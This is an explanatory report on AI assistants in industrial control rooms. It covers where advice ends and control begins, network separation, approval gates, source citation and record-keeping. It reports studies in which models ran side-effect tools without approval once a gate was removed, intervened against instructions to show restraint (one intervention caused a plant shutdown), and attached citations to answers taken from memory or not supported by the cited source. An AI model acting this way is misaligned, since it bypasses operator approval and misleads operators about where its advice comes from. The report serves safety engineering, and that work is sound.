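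Many owners will buy an assistant from an automation vendor that uses another company's language model. They should ask which usage terms apply to them and what happens if the model supplier changes the terms or suspends access. Operators need to be able to run the plant without the assistant if either happens.

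## Where does advice end and control begin?

Montana's law, the licence condition for US reactors and the usage terms of AI suppliers all depend on whether software advises a person or acts. Software acts when it carries out a control action, meaning any change to equipment, setpoints, alarms or control logic. A vendor can move an assistant towards control in small steps, for example by having it fill in a value or by adding a button, without anyone deciding that it should control the plant.

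### Four levels of autonomy

NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which its consultancy Adelard produced for ONR in March, sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy. The right-hand column applies them to the separator.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information but no suggested actions or interpretation | Displays the procedure and the current level |
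| Advice | Suggests actions, which the operator must actively accept | Recommends reducing the flow into the vessel |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, while the operator can step in or veto them | Moves the level setpoint by up to 2% |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex sequences across several systems | Brings the whole unit back to normal after an upset |

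On this scale, software that highlights an unusual reading or predicts when a machine will need maintenance is giving advice. An alarm explainer that names a stuck outlet valve as the cause is therefore also giving advice, even if it doesn't recommend an action.

NCC Group finds advice harder to justify than information because operators can usually verify information by other means. An operator can check a reported level of 80% against another gauge, but no gauge shows whether the assistant is right to recommend reducing the flow. To judge that, the operator needs to understand why the assistant recommended it. NCC Group doubts that AI models will be able to meaningfully explain their own behaviour, because it comes from data and not from a working model of the plant.

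Information can also mislead operators. Software that only retrieves documents may be relatively easy to justify, but a summary can leave out a critical fact, and the operator has no way to notice the omission.

In one respect, limited control can be easier to justify than advice. If the software can only move a setpoint between 45% and 55%, engineers can list the ways it might fail and check that every value in the range is safe. They cannot do this for free-text advice, which might recommend anything, including bypassing the trip. But a safe range is not enough to justify using AI. As NCC Group points out, a random number generator could stay within the same range, so the owner must also show that the AI works better than conventional equipment. An AI controller may also overreact to slight noise in its inputs and make a steady process oscillate.

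With full autonomy, engineers are unlikely to be able to identify every sequence of actions. A monitor could then react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. NCC Group recommends developing and trialling ways to justify AI up to the level of limited control before attempting full autonomy.

### Three borderline cases

The definitions suggest a practical test, which is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. Advice has no effect until someone accepts it, whereas limited control goes ahead unless someone stops it. The table applies this test to features a vendor might add to an assistant.

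| Feature | If the operator does nothing | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| A new setpoint already typed into the box | The old setpoint stays | Advice |
| The same, but the value takes effect after 30 seconds | The setpoint changes | Limited control |
| A button that accepts one specific action | Nothing changes | Advice |
| A button that accepts a goal, such as "bring the level down" | Nothing changes, but one click lets the software choose the actions | Limited control or full autonomy |
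| A ranked list beside the full alarm list | Every alarm stays visible | Advice |
| Automatic suppression of alarms in the control system | Some alarms disappear | Limited control |

A pre-filled setpoint is still advice, but it makes accepting the proposed value easier than thinking of an alternative. An operator who has to type the number has at least one more chance to notice that it is wrong. The display should also show the current value next to the proposed one, because the operator can't tell from "52" alone whether the change is large.

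An operator who clicks accept on "reduce inlet flow from 100 to 90" authorises one change. If the software can revise its plan after the click, the operator has also approved actions that nobody has seen yet.

Alarms are the easiest case to misjudge because suppressing one in the control system is a control action even though no valve moves. It can stop an operator from responding at all. An assistant that filters only its own copy of the alarm list changes nothing in the plant, but the effect is almost the same if operators no longer look at the original list.

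One product can contain several of these features, so a single label for the whole assistant may be wrong. An owner should classify each feature separately and do so again after every update.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published voluntary guidance that also distinguishes software that recommends actions from software that takes them.

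CISA's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where "safety" means functional safety.

It is debatable whether an assistant that recommends a shutdown "makes" a safety decision. Literally, the operator makes it, and the same guidance accepts AI recommendations that support operators' decisions. But one of the agencies' reasons is that false information could reach the people who decide, which applies equally to advice. A cautious owner would not rely on the assistant alone for a decision such as whether to shut the separator's inlet.

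CISA suggests putting recommendations from "passive" systems, which only give advice, through the plant's existing change management process. This works for maintenance advice, which engineers can take days to review. An operator responding to an alarm may have only minutes, so they would probably be the only reviewer.

"Active" systems influence control directly, and problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies advise owners to limit active control that has no person in the loop. If AI updates the control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person must intervene. The plant should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

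Some equipment now comes with AI built in. CISA advises owners to require that vendors disclose AI features, let owners disable them, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms would help an owner notice when an update turns an advisory feature into one that acts.

### Keeping the assistant away from the controls

Instructing a model not to operate the controls is a weak safeguard because the model may not follow the instruction. The plant's networks have to enforce the boundary between advice and control.

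A read-only link is the simplest way to do this. The assistant can fetch measurements, but the control system rejects any attempt to write. However, read-only access is often just a software setting, which someone can change by mistake. The assistant's server also keeps a permanent connection into the plant's network, which an attacker who took over the server could try to exploit.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out, directly or through an intermediary, and no outside system has standing access to the plant. For data that goes on to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit trail. A data diode can enforce this because its hardware passes data in only one direction.

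NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, has a similar design called NAMUR Open Architecture. It sends plant data out over a second channel that does not affect the existing control system, which NAMUR says makes it suitable for older plants too. PROCESS Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* describes the security gateway between the two sides, which must let data out without compromising the security of core process control.

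With one-way transfer, the assistant's answer cannot return through the same channel, so operators have to read it on a separate screen and enter any change by hand. This takes longer, but a fault in the assistant cannot directly move a valve. A one-click accept button needs a route back into the control system, so an owner who adds one gives up some of this separation.

The alternative is to run the model inside the plant's own network, as Fu and Gabriel did at two gas power plants cut off from outside networks. This avoids an outside connection but puts the model closer to the controls, so the limits on what it can write matter more.

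### How NAMUR checks a request

NAMUR also has a recommendation, NE 178 (Verification of Request), on how outside applications can send recommended actions back to the core control system without endangering the plant's safety or availability, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) built a prototype from a draft of the recommendation, using a single water tank. In their example, an outside application sends the plant a request to stop the water supply.

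| Step | What the software does | In the water tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Confirms who is asking and what access they have | The application presents its credentials |
| Verification | Tests the request against rules set by the plant owner | The application may only ask to open or close the inlet valve |
| Mapping | Translates the request into a specific change | "Stop the water" becomes "close valve 0041" |
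| Acceptance | Checks that the plant is ready, including any staff who must be present | This request needs no staff, so it passes |
| Mapping verification | Checks whether the change is needed and possible | The level must be above the midpoint between its limits |

If a request contains several changes, the software makes all of them or none. It records each request and reply with the time, and reports the result to the application without revealing how the plant works internally.

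None of these steps requires a person to approve the request. Pakala and Diedrich report that the draft called for efforts to automate acceptance and avoid human involvement. An owner whose licence, contract or policy requires human approval has to add it separately.

The checks establish only whether a request is allowed, so a request based on a wrong diagnosis can still pass. As with alarms, the last check needs a sensor that the assistant did not rely on. Otherwise, if a level sensor sticks at a high reading, the software could approve opening the separator's outlet valve until the vessel empties and gas enters the liquid line.

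### An approval gate on a model of the Greek grid

An approval gate is a technical block that stops a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. The most thorough test of one for a control-room assistant is in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026). The paper describes an assistant that answers questions about a simulated version of the Greek transmission network, using real measurements.

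The language model has no direct access to the simulation or its data. It can only propose a call to one of nine approved tools, or give an answer, and fixed software checks each proposal. That software enforces four rules:

- only approved tools run;
- no request exceeds its limit on steps, normally five;
- no tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval;
- every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the underlying calculations or the validated request.

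When the model proposes using a tool that has side effects, the software suspends the call and issues a single-use approval token. The token is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, and by default it expires after five minutes. The operator approves the call through a separate prompt on the dashboard, so nothing typed into the chat counts as approval.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks and ran each one three times with each of four models, for 1,416 runs in total. Some tasks included missing data, failed services or attempts to make the assistant break its rules. No rule was broken in any run. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the model.

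The researchers then removed the fixed software and ran the suite again with one of the models. All 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it, and only 39% of answers had numbers fully supported by the calculations. The unapproved actions show that a model given a tool will not necessarily stop to ask permission, so something outside the model has to make it stop. They do not show that the model was trying to escape control, since most of these tasks asked for the action.

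When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model, it also followed all four rules, but it chose the right tool in only 77% of ordinary tasks, compared with 97% for the model. The safeguards came from the fixed software, and the model added flexibility with language.

The result is strong evidence for this design, but only 180 of the 1,416 runs tested the approval rule directly. With no failures in 180 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7% at 95% confidence, and these runs were not fully independent because they repeated the same tasks. The tools that required approval were a line-outage simulation and two forecasts, and none of them switched real equipment.

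The rules also cannot ensure that an answer is right. In a separate set of 590 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs in 11 of 310 ordinary tasks. It sometimes answered a question about demand with a forecast of generation, or used the wrong day, so the answer was wrong even though every number was genuine. In three other runs, the request named two power lines but the model's proposal included only one. The gate held the proposal as usual but could not detect the missing line.

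An operator might have caught that mistake, but in the study a script approved the proposals in place of operators. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether people notice such errors. The study shows that a gate can make approval compulsory, but not how carefully people will approve proposals.

### Models that act within checked limits

Two studies of simulated chemical processes went further and let models act without an operator's approval, subject to automatic checks.

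*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from faults in a mixing unit and a stirred reactor. One agent planned the recovery and another proposed the actions. Software then simulated the result, checked it against operating limits and interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions, and sent failed proposals back for revision. If the agents found no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system took over.

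GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, recovered the mixing unit in all 60 runs and the reactor in 28 of 30. The older GPT-4o-mini recovered them in 51 and 23 runs. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, mostly failing because it kept proposing settings that the checks rejected. Newer models would probably do better, but they would not remove the main limitation that Vyas and colleagues identify, which is that a simulation can only test actions against faults that someone has already modelled. The agents were also told which fault had occurred, while a real operator may have to work that out.

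*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* used a harder test, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant with a reactor, separator and recycle loop. The model could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, run four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move valves directly. Software checked every proposal against fixed limits and simulated the effects of most proposals over the next six hours. Those simulations used the plant's exact state and the disturbance affecting it, information that no real plant could provide.

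Four model configurations each went through 39 simulated 48-hour episodes, and three of the 156 episodes ended in an automatic shutdown. Basic control alone had 15 shutdowns in 39 episodes, so the models helped. But the plant's full conventional control system had no shutdowns and produced more than the models did.

The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that basic control would have handled without help. They did so despite instructions to show restraint and an accurate forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. One of these interventions caused a shutdown. The model made five changes in under six hours in response to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and about seven hours later a vessel had drained to its trip limit.

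Every action in the three failed episodes had passed the checks. The software tested each action separately and looked only six hours ahead, which was too short to show how several reasonable changes would combine. An operator who approves an assistant's suggestions one at a time could miss the same problem. The approval screen should therefore show the whole plan, the changes already made and the expected result of doing nothing.

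The study recommends a gate that blocks any intervention when the plant is likely to stay within limits without one. In a small pilot with a cautious gate of this kind, the model managed the plant for only 41% of the time before handing over to an operator, compared with all of the time without the gate. This would be a much smaller loss for an advisory assistant, since the operator is already in charge.

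### Does "advisory only" keep software outside the safety rules?

A vendor might argue, with some force, that functional safety rules do not apply to an "advisory only" assistant. If the assistant has no route to the controls, no fault in it can move a valve. The operator still has the instruments, the procedures and the authority to ignore the assistant, and the trip does not depend on it. Operators have always taken advice from manuals and colleagues without anyone certifying the advice to a SIL.

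NCC Group accepts that an owner may need no further measures to detect or prevent an AI system's failures if the system has no safety function and its failure could not plausibly cause a hazard. NCC Group suggests that early adopters start with such uses.

A system with no connection to a safety function may still affect it. NCC Group gives the example of AI that analyses a plant's logs. The software cannot trip anything, but an operator will interpret its output and may act on it. The owner therefore has to consider who receives the output as well as what the system is connected to.

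A language model's advice is more like a colleague's than a manual's, because an owner can approve a manual's text in advance. At Marshall, such advice came from an analyst who explained away the leak alarms without ever touching the controls.

NCC Group considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the behaviour of an AI component by itself, so the vendor's case for using it has to rest mainly on the system around it. For an advisory assistant, the main safeguard in that system is the operator's judgement. If an owner relies on that judgement to catch bad advice, the safety analysis must also cover how advice affects the operator.

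"Advisory only" is a useful description of what the software can do to the plant directly, provided that the network enforces that limit. The assistant still needs a safety assessment, because it is meant to influence what operators do. How much assessment it needs depends on the decision it influences, and on whether the operator has independent evidence and enough time to use it. A tool that finds manuals for routine work needs little. If the assistant advises on an alarm that the owner counts as a protection layer, the analysis of that layer should cover the assistant's errors.

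An owner can also make the advice easier to assess by limiting the assistant to recommending steps from a list the owner has approved, just as the chemical-plant study gave its model a fixed set of permitted actions. Engineers could then review every possible recommendation in advance and leave out any that would bypass the trip. The assistant might still recommend the wrong step or recommend a step at the wrong time, so operators would need to check its choice against the instruments.

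## What must an answer show about its sources?

An operator who gets a recommendation during an alarm has a few minutes to decide whether to trust it, and the quickest check is to look at its sources. Source traceability means being able to follow each statement in an answer back to the document revision or measurement behind it. Regulators do not yet require this for every answer, but an owner would struggle to meet several existing duties without it.

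### Three meanings of traceability

Safety engineers and AI researchers use "traceable" for different things, so a vendor's claim that its assistant is traceable needs a follow-up question.

| Meaning | What someone can follow | Where rules ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source traceability | A statement in an answer, back to a document or reading | Document control and data-quality rules cover the sources, but not each answer |
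| Requirements traceability | A safety requirement, through design and code to a test | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, for safety functions |
| Explainability | An output, back to the model's internal workings | ONR's policy, in proportion to how much safety depends on the AI |

Suppose a separator's trip must shut the inlet when the level reaches 90%. Requirements traceability lets an engineer follow that requirement to the code that compares the level with 90%, and then to the test that proves the code works. NCC Group finds that an engineer can't do this for an AI component, because its behaviour comes from training data. Retraining the model to correct one error can also change its behaviour on inputs it handled well before. Citations in an assistant's answers don't make its behaviour traceable to requirements, so a vendor can't offer them as evidence that the assistant meets IEC 61508.

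NCC Group wants the interface to let operators query both the AI's reasoning and the data it used. The data is more useful, since NCC Group itself doubts that models can explain their own reasoning. Explaining a model's inner workings is a research problem, and an operator responding to an alarm has little use for such an explanation.

"Traceability" can also refer to tracing data. According to Nuclear News, participants in the OECD nuclear agency's mock safety case suggested "data traceability and audit", mainly because they were concerned about the quality of training data.

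### What the rules ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on what an answer must show. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the plant owner to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

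The article doesn't mention citations. Showing sources would be a sensible way to comply, since "reduce the inlet flow" is hard to interpret without knowing where the advice came from. But a vendor could try to comply in other ways. The information goes to the plant owner, so an accuracy figure in the instructions may never appear on the operator's screen.

Document control rules apply to the sources themselves. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, requires a company to make controlled documents available where people need them and to control changes to them, for example by numbering versions. For US nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires authorised staff to approve procedures and drawings before release, and requires the owner to ensure that people use them where the work takes place. Chemical plants must also keep their procedures current.

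Neither these rules nor the grid and pipeline rules require a citation for each answer. But if an assistant paraphrases a procedure without naming the revision, the owner will find it hard to show that operators are working from the approved revision.

### What a plant needs

An answer should first show the approved revision it relies on. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in use at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. The assistant searches controlled documents, logbooks, maintenance requests and staff chat, and links each citation to the original record. Old chat messages can help with troubleshooting, but nobody approved them as instructions, so an answer should show a source's status as well as its name. The facility updates its index once a day, which could leave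 a withdrawn procedure in the assistant for hours, whereas a plant would need to remove it at once.

The operator also needs the exact passage, because a citation that names only the manual still leaves them to search it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which aircraft technicians spent 20% to 40% of their time looking for information. Maintaining one connector on an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Technicians sometimes start work without reading the manual fully, partly because searching it takes so long.

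*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes citing only the relevant words, arguing that even a cited sentence or paragraph can contain a lot of irrelevant text. This saves reading time but is risky for procedures, where a short quotation could omit a condition such as "only after closing the inlet". It seems safer to show the whole step and highlight the relevant words.

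An answer must name the instrument behind each reading and give the time and any quality warning. It must also distinguish a command from a measurement, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not do.

An answer needs to visibly mark anything the model has inferred, so that operators can tell it from a procedure's text at a glance.

Finally, the assistant must be able to refuse to answer, for example by replying "no approved source found". Otherwise, a rule that every answer must carry a citation could encourage the model to invent one. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which models had to cite a source for every subtopic, although the supplied papers did not cover some subtopics. When a rule confined the models to the supplied papers, citations from outside that set dropped to zero. There is little evidence on refusal in plants. Sainju and colleagues' 50 test questions included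 only one that the records could not answer.

### Tracing answers to the control logic at two gas plants

Fu and Gabriel give the fullest account of source traceability in working plants. Their first prototype read connections from a 6,979-page PDF, but only about half of those connections were real (a connection precision of 0.51). They could not measure how many real connections it missed.

The PDF caused much of the trouble. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, but the model still reported components on them. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and connections between pages disappeared. Citing the right page would not have solved these problems, because the PDF was only a picture of the logic. The native export that replaced it lists every block's inputs and outputs. The team rebuilds its database from a new export whenever the logic changes and never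 mixes revisions, so each answer traces back to one known configuration.

The assistant accepts eight kinds of question, such as what feeds a block or what lies upstream of an alarm, and runs a fixed query for each. The fixed queries returned identical evidence on all three runs of each question, while the self-planning agent's evidence overlapped by only 0.61 on average, where 1 means identical. The fixed design also gave more correct answers (94% against 85%), but its repeatability matters more for traceability. If an investigator repeats an operator's question after an incident, the fixed design will find the same evidence, as long as the plant has kept that version of the database.

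Fixed queries were also faster. Half of the answers arrived within 4.8 seconds, compared with 14.2 for the agent, and 95% within 12.7 seconds, compared with 108.6. The software limits each search to a set number of steps or components and records when it stops at that limit. The operator should see that warning too, because a trace that stops early can miss the real cause.

These results have clear limits. The test centred on one alarm, and its 40 questions came from only eight templates. Software wrote the reference answers, a model marked the test, and no independent person reviewed the results. The only field example is the replayed shutdown of October 2025, and both evaluations used one vendor's control format.

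The paper's sample answer also shows why an assistant needs to mark its inferences. Asked what produces a particular trip signal, the assistant traced the signal to a logical equation and correctly matched each letter in the equation to a named input, which an engineer can check against the displayed logic. Its summary then called the input L14HT a "high-temperature condition" and described signals such as TNK14HR1 as tank indicators, but nothing in the published trace supports those meanings. In the standard numbering of electrical devices, 14 stands for an underspeed switch, so these signals probably concern shaft speed, and the model seems to have guessed from the letters. An operator would have seen sound evidence and a doubtful explanation in the same answer, with nothing to distinguish them.

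### A bad and a good answer about the separator

The separator's high-level alarm has sounded, and the operator asks why the level is high and what to do next. The details in both answers are invented. A bad answer might read:

> The level is high because the outlet valve has stuck. This is a common fault. Open the bypass line and monitor the level until it returns to normal. Source: Separator Operating Manual.

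The answer is fluent and has a citation, but it presents a guess about the valve as a fact and gives no readings. The manual may well cover stuck valves and bypass lines in general, but this vessel has no bypass. The citation gives no revision or page number, so the operator would have to search the manual to find that out.

A better answer puts a source beside every line:

| Answer | Source shown beside it |
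|---|---|
| "Reduce flow into the separator. If the level reaches 85%, shut the inlet." | Procedure SEP-12, revision 7 (approved), step 3, full text |
| The level is 81% and rising. | Level sensor A, 02:14:05, good quality |
| A separate gauge reads 80%. | Level gauge B, 02:14:03, good quality |
| The control system has ordered the outlet valve to open fully. | Command signal, 02:14:05 |
| The valve is 20% open. | Position sensor, 02:14:04, good quality |
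| The outlet valve may have stuck. | **Inferred** from the command and position; the position sensor could also be faulty |

The approved step comes first because it applies whatever the cause. Fixed software can copy the first five lines directly from the procedure and the instruments. Similarly, displayed numbers in the Greek grid study had to come from calculations or the validated request. Only the last line requires a language model, and the operator can follow the procedure without believing that line.

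If the operator then asks about a bypass, the assistant should report that it found none in the current drawings or procedures for this vessel. It should not claim that none exists, since the search may have missed a document.

The better answer takes longer to read, which is a drawback during an alarm. A display could shorten the reading time by keeping the step in large type at the top and the readings in a fixed place beside it, so that operators learn where to look.

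### How often do citations support the answer?

The most relevant measurements come from medicine, aircraft maintenance and the X-ray facility, not from control rooms. They suggest that current models are good at attaching citations but much less reliable at choosing sources that support everything in the answer.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines, with instructions to support each claim with an exact quotation. Most models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but even the best models' quotations fully supported only 72% to 78% of claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%.

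In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the answer. One answer gave a dose of aspirin and the week of pregnancy to start it, but the quotation mentioned only the dose. The equivalent at the separator would be an answer that recommends cutting the inlet flow by 10% and quotes a step that gives no figure. Some answers also strengthened a recommendation, for example from "should" to "must".

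When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. Much of the problem was therefore poor quoting rather than invention. But an operator has no time to find the rest of the evidence, which is another reason for software to display whole steps. The test was also fairly easy, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question.

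Results were worse on unsolved research questions in biomedicine. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it.

At the X-ray facility, about 73% of the documents the assistant cited were used in the reference answers, and it cited 57% to 66% of the documents used in those answers. These figures count whole documents, so they don't show whether a cited passage supports a particular statement. They may also understate the assistant's performance, because each reference answer used only two or three passages and other documents could have been relevant.

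Sainju and colleagues then kept the search the same and tried ten models for writing the answer. The share of essential facts that the answers included varied by about 12 percentage points, but the share of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Larger models did not consistently make fewer unsupported claims, and one of the smaller models had the lowest rate. An owner who chooses a model only by how complete its answers are could choose one that adds many unsupported claims.

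An assistant can cite the right page only if its search finds that page. Ha and colleagues tested a search tool on 400 questions about a 961-page aircraft maintenance manual, including its diagrams. The tool returned the right page among its first five results for 93.37% of questions and missed it for about one in 15. It took about 12 seconds on average to find the pages and another 5 to write an answer. That is fine for a technician in a hangar, but an operator responding to an alarm would notice the delay.

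Language models did much of the marking in these studies, and they make mistakes too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on whether a source supports a claim. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on a deliberately hard test, measured by F1, which combines false alarms with misses and equals 1 for a perfect marker. Zhang and colleagues' figures are more reliable, because their model's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human markers.

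### Why a correct citation may not be the real source

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct, because the document supports the statement, but not faithful, because the document did not influence what the model wrote.

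Where the model got a number matters to an operator because procedures change. If the approved procedure gives a limit of 85%, the operator can rely on that figure even if the model remembered it from training. But if the owner lowers the limit to 80%, the model may keep giving 85% and cite the new revision as its source.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models took their answers from the retrieved passages or from memory. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false value, usually a different date, and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, it had used its memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

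The six models were small, with at most about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the rates may not apply to the strongest models. The rates are still relevant to plants that keep their data on site. Fu and Gabriel's assistant, for example, runs on a single local server, and they tested it with an open model of 35 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues tested only one model family at several sizes, and its larger models generally relied on memory more often.

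Abbas and colleagues tested a standard type of language model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at picking out the answers from memory. A simpler software check, which tests whether each number in the answer appears in the cited passage, looks more promising for plant limits. Abbas and colleagues had deliberately removed the original value from every passage in their experiment, so this check would have exposed the mismatch. It would still miss a correct number attached to the wrong valve.

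Wallat and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in an older model, Command R+. They copied short phrases from its answers into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they chose it at random, and in 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited. They designed the test to provoke the fault, so 57% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

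### Do people check citations when time is short?

The closest evidence comes from people using chatbots and research tools who were not also running a plant. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

Time pressure makes checking less likely. *PaperTrail* (2026) studied a tool that links claims in research answers to their evidence. Participants had about 20 minutes, and more than half mentioned lack of time as an obstacle. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An operator may have less than half that time, with other alarms sounding.

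Checking sources does help those who do it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered correctly despite wrong advice from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and they had checked its sources in 7 of them. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and people who check sources may be more careful in other ways. Extra attention may also not be enough to catch bad references. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent more time on answers with references, but found no evidence that they noticed when the links were invalid.

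An owner should therefore assume that many operators won't open a link during an alarm. The approved step and the current readings need to be on the screen already, in full. For the most important alarms, engineers can check the guidance against its sources in advance, as the experts at Port Arthur did, so the operator only has to compare it with the instruments.

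## What records must be kept of advice and human review?

After an accident, investigators need to know what the assistant told the operator and what the operator did about it. In the Marshall accident, the NTSB could establish what the analyst said about the leak alarms and when he said it, which helped to explain why the pumps kept running. An assistant's answer may be lost once the operator closes it, and asking again can produce a different one. The plant therefore needs a review record, which stores what the assistant advised, who judged the advice, what they decided and what they did. Existing rules require parts of this record, but seldom the parts about the operator's judgement.

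### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor it in use. The vendor has to work out which events matter for those purposes.

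The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log who verified each result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance page, wrongly presents this as a minimum for every high-risk system. The vendor of a high-risk operator assistant could argue that its logs comply even if they never name the operator who judged the advice.

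Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires vendors to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for plant owners. Vendors and owners each have to keep only the logs they control. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the owner may control very few logs, so the contract should give the owner a copy.

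These duties start with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure.

Six months is a short time to keep records in a process plant, where faults can develop slowly. For example, the assistant might advise in January that a separator's slow outlet valve is harmless, and the valve might stick in September. By then the owner could have lawfully deleted the January advice, unless "a period that suits the system's purpose" means more than six months for such a plant.

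### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It matters mainly for an assistant supplied with a machine, such as a compressor.

The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two retention periods. A machine's control system must keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means interference with the software or hardware, since the regulation uses the word that way elsewhere, and not an operator's response to an alarm. For machinery with self-evolving behaviour, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. An assistant that only advises would rarely be such a safety system.

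The Digital Omnibus has also moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those in Article 19 of the AI Act on keeping logs, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, a compressor maker cannot know exactly what its assistant will have to log.

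### How long control rooms keep their records

Sector rules already set retention periods for control-room records. The US rules in the table do not mention AI. Owners should check the current wording of these rules, especially the nuclear rules that the NRC is rewriting.

| Rule | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Six months |
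| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions and safety software versions | Five years after upload |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machinery | Data on safety decisions by software | One year |
| Grid: NERC standard TOP-001 | Operator logs and voice recordings | 90 days |
| Grid: NERC standard TOP-001 | Most other evidence of compliance | Current calendar year and the one before |
| Oil pipelines: 49 CFR 195.404 | Daily records of pump-station pressure and of abnormal or emergency operation | Three years |
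| Chemical plants: 29 CFR 1910.119 | Incident investigation reports | Five years |
| Nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.71 | Required records with no other set period | Until the licence ends |

Whether an assistant's answers belong in any of these records must be inferred. An answer that an operator used during an abnormal pipeline operation seems to belong in the three-year record of that operation. A chemical plant's incident investigation report must identify the factors that contributed to the incident. If bad advice was one of them, the report will be kept longer than the log needed to prove it, unless the owner preserves the log too.

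The required retention periods also differ, so four months after a grid event, a company that keeps records only for the minimum time may still have the assistant's answer but not the recording of two operators discussing it. The simplest remedy is to keep all records of an event for the longest period that applies to any of them, and to suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs. OSHA's rule gives employers 48 hours to start an investigation, so automatic deletion needs to stop before then.

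Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete records early. If operators ask 200 questions a day and each record takes up 50 kilobytes, a year's records need less than 4 gigabytes.

### The logging standards are still drafts

Two standards should eventually make Article 12 more specific. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on what AI systems should log, and the European standard EN 18229-1 builds on it. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In September, the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a final draft. The entry for the previous draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gave 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition.

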